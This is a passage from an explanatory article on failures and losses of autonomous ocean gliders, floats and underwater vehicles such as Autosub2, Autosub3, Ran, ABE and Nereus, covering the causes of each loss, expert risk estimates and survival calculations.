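These causes are less certain than the counts suggest, because the study assumes that laboratories diagnosed each fault correctly. The same researchers write in their paper on lost communication that wrong diagnoses are alarmingly frequent. In one case, an apparent battery fault was a leak. Diagnosis is hardest when the glider never returns. After a Seaglider disappeared in October 2011 while monitoring an underwater eruption off the Canary Islands, experts considered a modem failure the most likely cause but gave it a probability of only 46%.

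Rudnick and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response to the European results, which they called "rather grim". They argue that experienced operators can do much better. Their figure for survival to 100 days rises to 95% if they count only losses and failures that leave the glider uncontrollable.

The two survival rates measure slightly different things. A critical problem on a Spray did not always end the mission. One glider lost its tail fin, probably to fishing gear, and spent the rest of its 375-day mission working as a drifting float. The Spray study also leaves out 66 missions shorter than five days. Most were planned tests, but 28 ended early because of problems.

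Losses are easier to compare. The European gliders disappeared about five times as often per year at sea as the Spray. Five of the ten European losses were in polar waters, where emergency recovery is difficult, but even without them the European rate would be more than twice the Spray's. Experience probably explains much of the remaining difference, though the Spray's design may also be better.

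The glider was recovered in at least 53 of the 63 European missions that ended early. This is encouraging evidence that emergency systems and recovery crews work together, though the study does not show how often recovery depended on the drop weight.

Operators can also plan for failures. If each glider has a probability p of failing, the chance that at least one of N survives is 1 − pᴺ. Brito and colleagues put p at 0.73 for a 180-day mission by a deep glider, so a team would need ten gliders for a 95% chance that at least one lasts the full mission. The Spray team kept gliders on three lines off California 97% of the time from 2009 by replacing them about every 100 days, which was possible because the lines were close enough to shore for small boats to reach.

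### When it is safer to stay down

A glider or float that comes up under sea ice cannot reach a satellite and may damage its antenna or become trapped. Argo floats are drifting instruments that usually measure the water as they rise and then report by satellite. They can be programmed to avoid ice, using their existing thermometers to estimate whether any is overhead.

Seawater freezes at about −1.9 °C, and water just below winter sea ice is usually close to that temperature. In a version of the ice-avoidance rule for the Weddell Sea, the rising float takes the median temperature between about 50 and 20 metres deep. If the median is below −1.79 °C, the float stops rising, stores its measurements and goes back down. It tries again on its next cycle and sends the stored data once it reaches open water.

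Using the median prevents one unusual reading from determining whether the float surfaces. If the readings are −1.84, −1.83, −1.85, −1.60 and −1.82 °C, the median is −1.83 °C and the float stays down. The single warm reading raises the mean to −1.788 °C, just above the threshold, so a float that used the mean would continue to the surface.

The rule can fail in two ways. It can keep the float down when the surface above is open, either because the water is near freezing but no ice has formed or because there is a gap in the ice. The float then misses a chance to report and get a position fix. The rule can also let the float rise into ice that has drifted over warmer water, or that remains after the water below has begun to warm in spring. The float can also rise into an iceberg at any time of year.

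The threshold should depend on how much harm each error does. Suppose hitting the ice is 20 times as harmful as missing a chance to report. If p is the probability of ice, surfacing has an expected harm of 20p, and staying down has an expected harm of 1 − p. Surfacing is better only if p is below 1/21, or about 5%. The float should therefore stay down even when open water is much more likely than ice. But each missed report leaves more data on board, and all of it is lost if the float fails before it next surfaces.

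The temperature rule cannot protect a float under an ice shelf, the floating edge of an ice sheet. The shelf can be hundreds of metres thick, so the float hits its underside before reaching the layer where it would check for sea ice. One Argo float survived under ice shelves. Australia's science agency, CSIRO, released it in 2020 near the Totten Glacier in East Antarctica, according to Gizmodo's *Tiny Robot Lost Under Antarctic Ice for 8 Months*, and it drifted west and disappeared under the Denman and Shackleton ice shelves.

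The float spent about eight months there and measured the water from the seabed to the underside of the ice every five days (Envirotec's *Autonomous drifting robot survives under East Antarctic ice shelf* (2025)), which would make nearly 50 profiles. CSIRO's *Robot float survives Antarctic ice* (2025) calls them the first line of ocean measurements beneath an East Antarctic ice shelf. Over two and a half years, the float collected nearly 200 profiles along a 300-kilometre route. The results, published in *Science Advances*, help explain how the ocean melts the ice from below (Noble's *Argo Float Built by Teledyne Webb Research Delivers Rare Under‑Ice Data* (2026)).

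The float had no position fixes under the ice. Vozpópuli's *The return of the robot that “banged its head” against the ice* describes how researchers reconstructed its route by comparing the depths at which it hit the ice with satellite measurements of how far the ice extends below the water.

The float was meant to survey the ocean around the Totten Glacier (Rintoul, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026), and no onboard rule brought it out from under the ice shelves. "We got lucky," said Steve Rintoul, an oceanographer on the team. The float's survival shows that a float can withstand months of contact with the ice, but this one case doesn't show how often that happens. While it was under the shelves, its operators couldn't tell whether it had been destroyed.

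## Vehicles lost under ice shelves and in the deep ocean

The Argo float that drifted under two Antarctic ice shelves came out by luck, but Autosub2, an AUV built by Britain's National Oceanography Centre, was lost. It became trapped under the Fimbul ice shelf on February 16, 2005, beneath 250 metres of ice and about 15 kilometres from open water, according to *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007). It had already returned from one mission under the shelf. The National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action* says a beacon gave the vehicle's exact position, but the team had no way to recover it.

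### An inquiry without the vehicle

The board of inquiry concluded that a technical failure had caused the loss of Autosub2 but could not identify which one, because it had no vehicle to examine. It instead estimated how likely each possible failure was to have caused the loss, and found an abort command and a loss of power equally likely (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*).

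An abort makes the vehicle drop a weight and rise, which under an ice shelf leaves it stuck against the ice. A false alarm could therefore have trapped Autosub2 even if it was otherwise working properly.

The beacon could not show whether the vehicle had aborted or lost power, because in either case it would lie still under the ice. A beacon with its own battery and two tones, one reserved for aborts, might have distinguished the two cases.

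The board also estimated where the fault had probably originated.

| Origin of the fault | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Manufacture or assembly | 52% |
| Maintenance | 25% |
| Design | 14% |
| Operations | 7% |
| External factors | 1% |

These figures are the opinions of experts whom the board brought together to agree on a single answer. Griffiths and Trembanis warn that this method can lead to groupthink. The ranking is still plausible, since an AUV has many electrical connectors and each can leak or lose contact. Connectors had already caused severe problems on Autosub2's 2003 expedition. However, the National Oceanography Centre's *Muddy Nose* attributes those problems to the connectors' design, which the board thought a less likely source this time.

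Strutt recommends strict quality checks during manufacture and assembly, especially of connectors and wiring. The board found that the engineers had followed sound practice but had no formal procedure for assessing reliability or risk, which it called a major management weakness. It recommended that the centre develop a risk management strategy and analyse the vehicle's reliability before every campaign.

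### Judging old faults in new surroundings

The centre's next vehicle, Autosub3, was also going to work under an ice shelf. Its engineers had too few missions under ice shelves to calculate the risk from past losses. They did have a detailed record of faults in open water, so they asked experts what would have happened if each fault had occurred elsewhere.

The experts estimated how likely each fault was to cause the loss of the vehicle in open water, near the coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Earlier estimates had relied on Griffiths, who worked closely with the vehicle's developers, and the first had allowed only two answers, certain loss or no loss. The new questionnaire went to outside specialists and took three to four hours to complete. To help them calibrate their answers, Griffiths and Trembanis told them that eight of the first ten Seagliders had disappeared, but apparently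 none of about 150 AUVs made by Hydroid had.

*Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) gives the average answer of each of eight outside experts across 63 faults. The table shows the lowest and highest of these averages and the mean of all eight.

| Environment | Lowest expert | Highest expert | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.2% | 7.2% | 2.2% |
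| Coastal water | 0.3% | 9.8% | 2.7% |
| Under sea ice | 1.7% | 28% | 11% |
| Under an ice shelf | 7.1% | 39% | 26% |

All eight considered an ice shelf the most dangerous place for a fault, but they disagreed much more about how dangerous each environment was. In open water the highest average was 34 times the lowest, and under an ice shelf it was between five and six times the lowest.

The more optimistic and more pessimistic experts nearly agreed about some faults. On one mission, a line had come loose, wrapped around the motor and jammed it. The optimists gave this a 98% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf, and the pessimists 83%. They disagreed more about a network failure that had made the vehicle abort and surface. The pessimists rated it the most dangerous fault, at 84%, but it was not among the optimists' top five, the lowest of which they rated at 41%. This kind of event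 might have trapped Autosub2.

Brito and Griffiths calculated a separate risk for each of the two groups because averaging them would have hidden the disagreement. The grouping, based on how each expert's answers were distributed, was rough. One member of the pessimistic group had almost the lowest average answer for ice shelves.

### From faults to a survival curve

Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, describe the resulting process as resting on judgement as much as on hard statistics. It uses a version of the Kaplan–Meier formula that researchers also applied to gliders:

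S(r) = Π (1 − P(eᵢ) / nᵢ), for all faults at distances shorter than r

S(r) is the chance of surviving to distance r. P(eᵢ) is the experts' estimate of the probability that fault i would have caused a loss, and nᵢ is the number of missions still running at the distance where the fault occurred. Autosub3 returned from all these missions, so the formula counts each fault as a fraction of a loss.

Suppose a fault occurs at 10 kilometres, when 40 missions are still running, and the experts give it an 80% chance of causing a loss. Survival falls to 1 − 0.8/40, or 98%. If a second fault occurs at 50 kilometres, with 20 missions still running and a 50% chance of loss, survival falls by another 2.5%, to about 96%.

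Small risks add up over a campaign. If each of four missions carries a 5% risk of loss, and the missions are independent, the chance that the vehicle returns from all of them is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The real chance would be lower if an undetected fault got worse from one mission to the next.

### Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier

Before the expedition to Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica, the centre's director set a maximum acceptable risk of losing Autosub3 for each of four possible sets of missions. The estimated risk exceeded the limit for all four sets.

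| Planned missions | Director's limit | Estimated risk, optimists to pessimists | Monitoring distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic set, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Basic set, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Full set, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Full set, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The engineers redesigned a faulty actuator, a motor unit that moves a control surface, and removed the faults of that mission from the calculation. They also required the vehicle to cover a monitoring distance in open water before it went under the ice, because many faults appear early in a mission and the ship can recover the vehicle in open water.

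This helps because, on the optimistic curve for an ice shelf, survival fell by about 10 percentage points over the first 30 kilometres and only about 2 over the next 70. A vehicle that has completed the first 30 kilometres therefore has about a 98% chance (0.88/0.90) of completing the next 70.

Removing old faults is harder to justify than monitoring, because it assumes the repair worked. Brito and Dawson (2020) later pointed out that nobody had studied how reliably experts judge whether a repair will prevent a fault from causing harm.

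In January 2009 the expedition found no sea ice in front of the glacier. Autosub3 made three successful trips 30 kilometres under the ice and back. Before the first trip, it ran a two-hour test, and the team checked its data.

On the fourth trip, mission 431, the vehicle was supposed to turn back 60 kilometres in, or earlier if it had to avoid a collision. After 55 kilometres, its collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice. The emergency ended the outward trip, but the damaged vehicle navigated back to its rendezvous in open water. It had discovered a seabed ridge about 300 metres high, and the lead scientist asked for two more missions to study the ridge.

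Three of the centre's own experts judged that the collision had a 58% chance of causing a loss. Brito and Griffiths added this to the record and fitted a smooth curve, known as a Weibull distribution:

S(r) = exp[−(r / 3055)^0.5716], with r in kilometres

The exponent 0.5716 is less than 1, so the risk per kilometre falls as a mission goes on. The reported risk for a 100-kilometre trip under the ice, after 48 kilometres of monitoring, was about 5%, or 9% for both missions combined. The director approved both missions.

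The reported figures seem too low. The curve gives a 5% risk for the distance from 48 to 100 kilometres, which is only 52 kilometres. Travelling 100 kilometres under the ice after the monitoring would take the vehicle from 48 to 148 kilometres, and the curve gives an 8% risk for that distance, or between 15% and 16% for both missions. The director might still have approved them, since he had accepted 20% for the full set of missions, but the decision would have been closer.

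After a short test, Autosub3 completed both missions. On one, it went 55 kilometres in and turned back when the gap between the seabed and the ice reached the minimum the team had set. Over the whole expedition, it travelled 510 kilometres under the ice.

The safe return fits the forecast, but it would also fit much higher or lower risks. With a 5% risk of loss on each of the six trips, the vehicle would have had a 74% chance of returning from all of them, and with a 10% risk, a 53% chance. The collision also suggests that luck played a part. The method's clearer benefit was that it gave the team a reason to watch the vehicle in open water first, and gave the director a limit to compare with the estimate when the scientists wanted to continue. The *Autosub Long Range risk assessment report* records that the centre was still using expert workshops in 2014, when it assessed a newer vehicle.

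### Ran's last mission

Ran, an AUV owned by the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, was 7.5 metres long and could travel up to 300 kilometres in 36 hours. Its navigation error was less than 0.08% of the distance travelled, or 80 metres after 100 kilometres, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Ran*. It could exchange acoustic messages with its ship only when the two were within 2 to 3 kilometres of each other, so it spent most of a mission under an ice shelf out of contact.

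Researchers programmed Ran's route in advance, although the vehicle could react to its surroundings. They often knew almost nothing about the shape of the water-filled cavity under the ice, so they built up their missions in stages, according to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, a US and British research programme. Ran started near the seabed and outside the ice, and the team used its measurements to help plan later missions closer to the underside of the ice.

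In 2022 Ran spent 27 days surveying beneath the Dotson ice shelf in West Antarctica, on single missions that lasted over 24 hours. The University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica* reports that it travelled over 1,000 kilometres in total and reached 17 kilometres into the cavity. Using sonar from about 50 metres below the ice, it mapped plateaus and dune-like shapes that existing models of melting could not explain.

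The team returned in 2024 to repeat the survey and look for changes. Ran completed one repeat dive under Dotson but did not appear at its rendezvous point on the expedition's last planned mission.

Ran must have been lost in January 2024, as the university says, because news of the loss appeared before that month ended. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration dates the loss to the first weekend of February. Expedition leader Anna Wåhlin said that Ran was very likely under the Dotson ice shelf, the target of its last mission, although early reports gave the impression that it had disappeared under Thwaites Glacier, where it had made several dives in January.

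The expedition's ship, the Korean icebreaker Araon, broke off its journey home to search for Ran with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones, but did not find it. The helicopters and drones could have spotted Ran only if it had reached open water. If the acoustic equipment had a range similar to that of Ran's own link, it could not have reached a vehicle deep inside the cavity.

The cause remains unknown. According to the University of Gothenburg, Wåhlin suspected that Ran got into trouble and that something then prevented it from getting out. The first problem could have been a fault in the vehicle, an error in its navigation or an unexpected shape in the ice.

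Wåhlin said that more than 40 earlier missions under ice had given the team confidence. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a vehicle with a 2% risk of loss per mission has a 45% chance of returning from all 40, and one with a 5% risk still has a 13% chance.

Ran's replacement, Ran II, is due in the winter of 2026–27. The University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* says the new vehicle will have the same capacity as Ran, with better navigation and "more robust decision support for emergencies". Both improvements would help in many of the situations that could have trapped Ran, but the cause of its loss is unknown, so nobody can test whether Ran II would have survived.

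### ABE and Nereus

Unlike a vehicle under an ice shelf, one in the deep ocean can usually float to the surface, but only if the parts that keep it afloat withstand the pressure.

The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) lost its Autonomous Benthic Explorer, ABE, off Chile on March 5, 2010. ABE was 15 years old and on its 222nd research dive. WHOI had brought it out of retirement because its successor was in use elsewhere. ABE reached the seabed about 3,000 metres down, released the weights that had helped it sink, and levelled off to check its ballast. Both of its transponders, which answered sound signals from the ship, then stopped replying.

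According to WHOI's *Pioneering Deep-Sea Robot Lost at Sea* (2010), researchers suspected that one of ABE's hollow glass flotation spheres had imploded. An implosion releases energy roughly equal to the pressure times the sphere's volume. At 3,000 metres, the pressure is about 30 million pascals, so a 40-litre sphere would release about 1.2 million joules, as much as 300 grams of TNT. WHOI believed that such an implosion would have shattered the other spheres too. ABE had several independent systems for returning to the surface, but the implosion would have destroyed them all at once.

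Four years later, WHOI lost Nereus at a depth of 9,990 metres in the Kermadec Trench, northeast of New Zealand. Nereus could work autonomously, but on this dive people controlled it through a thin optical fibre while watching live video. At 13:02 GMT on May 9, 2014, all five camera feeds went dark. This didn't alarm the crew at first, because the feeds also went dark at the end of every dive, when the crew cut the fibre to let the vehicle rise.

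This time, the separate acoustic link had failed as well. The crew repeatedly sent abort codes by sound and got no reply. Nereus also had wires that would dissolve without a command and drop its weights after 30 minutes, and again after six hours. The crew posted lookouts and waited for the vehicle to surface (WHOI, *FAQ*, 2014). Nearly 13 hours after losing contact, they saw pieces of it floating past the ship.

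A team member below decks probably heard the implosion. According to slides from UNOLS, which coordinates US research ships, the team member heard two loud sounds followed by a series like popping popcorn, at about the time contact was lost. Nobody officially logged the sounds, and their importance became clear only after the crew found the debris.

The debris showed that Nereus had imploded, but accounts differ on which part probably failed first. *R.I.P. Nereus* (Pratt, 2014) points to one or more of the ceramic spheres that provided buoyancy. The Hindu reports that a ceramic housing for other components may have collapsed and set off a chain reaction. To investigate, WHOI's engineers listed every part that could implode and assigned each a probability, according to later UNOLS slides.

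Nereus was lost despite live control, because a pilot cannot react to an implosion. Live control still gave investigators more evidence, since they had video up to the last moment and knew exactly where the vehicle was.

### Learning from a vehicle that does not return

Without a vehicle or its log, investigators depend on whatever signals and debris reached the surface.

| Vehicle | Last evidence | What it suggests |
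|---|---|---|
| Ran | Missed its rendezvous; no signal | Something went wrong during the mission |
| Autosub2 | Beacon under the ice | Trapped after an abort or a loss of power |
| ABE | Both transponders fell silent on the seabed | A sudden failure affecting several systems |
| Nereus | Video and acoustic link failed together; sounds; debris | An implosion |

Two signals that stop together are more informative than one. If a transponder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing by itself during a dive, two independent transponders will both fail on only one dive in a million. A single event that disabled both is therefore a much better explanation, even if no debris is found.

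When evidence from the last dive cannot explain the loss, investigators turn to the vehicle's fault history. This can show which kinds of fault are common, but the fault that caused the loss may never have occurred before, so the recommendations are broad. The Autosub2 inquiry could recommend improving the connectors but could not identify which connector, if any, had failed. Mars landing inquiries face the same problem when there is no telemetry from the descent.

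Operators could cheaply collect better evidence about losses. A ship that continuously recorded underwater sound would have a time-stamped record of an implosion like the one at the Kermadec Trench. A vehicle under ice could send its latest fault code along with its position, although this helps only if a receiver is within range. Griffiths and Trembanis also argue for publishing faults and losses openly, because experts judge risks better when they know which faults have led to losses.

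### Why owners still accept the risk

These vehicles carry no crew, so owners can treat a loss largely as a matter of money and lost research. Griffiths and Trembanis describe a process for setting an acceptable risk based on the cost of buying and running the vehicle, how much use the owner has already had from it, and the owner's willingness to take risks.

Replacing Nereus would have cost about $3.1 million, so a 10% risk of losing it on an expedition is an expected loss of $310,000, about the cost of 6 to 16 days on a research ship. That can be a reasonable price for data that no other instrument can collect.

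However, this calculation leaves out what happens if the owner cannot replace the vehicle. Insurance for Ran covered only its remaining value, and the university needed a large donation to buy another. WHOI received insurance money for Nereus but spent it on several lower-risk projects. According to Physics Today's *Destroyed deep-sea exploration vehicle will not be replaced* (2015), some of these could go as deep as Nereus and others could move around, but none could do both.

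A shipboard account in Scientific American's *To Hades and Back* quotes a saying among ocean researchers that you should never put anything in the sea that you cannot afford to lose. According to the account, the team could hardly afford to lose Nereus, but accepted the risk because keeping it ashore would also have meant giving up the research. Wåhlin took a similar view of Ran, calling its loss "a better end than it gathering dust in a garage".
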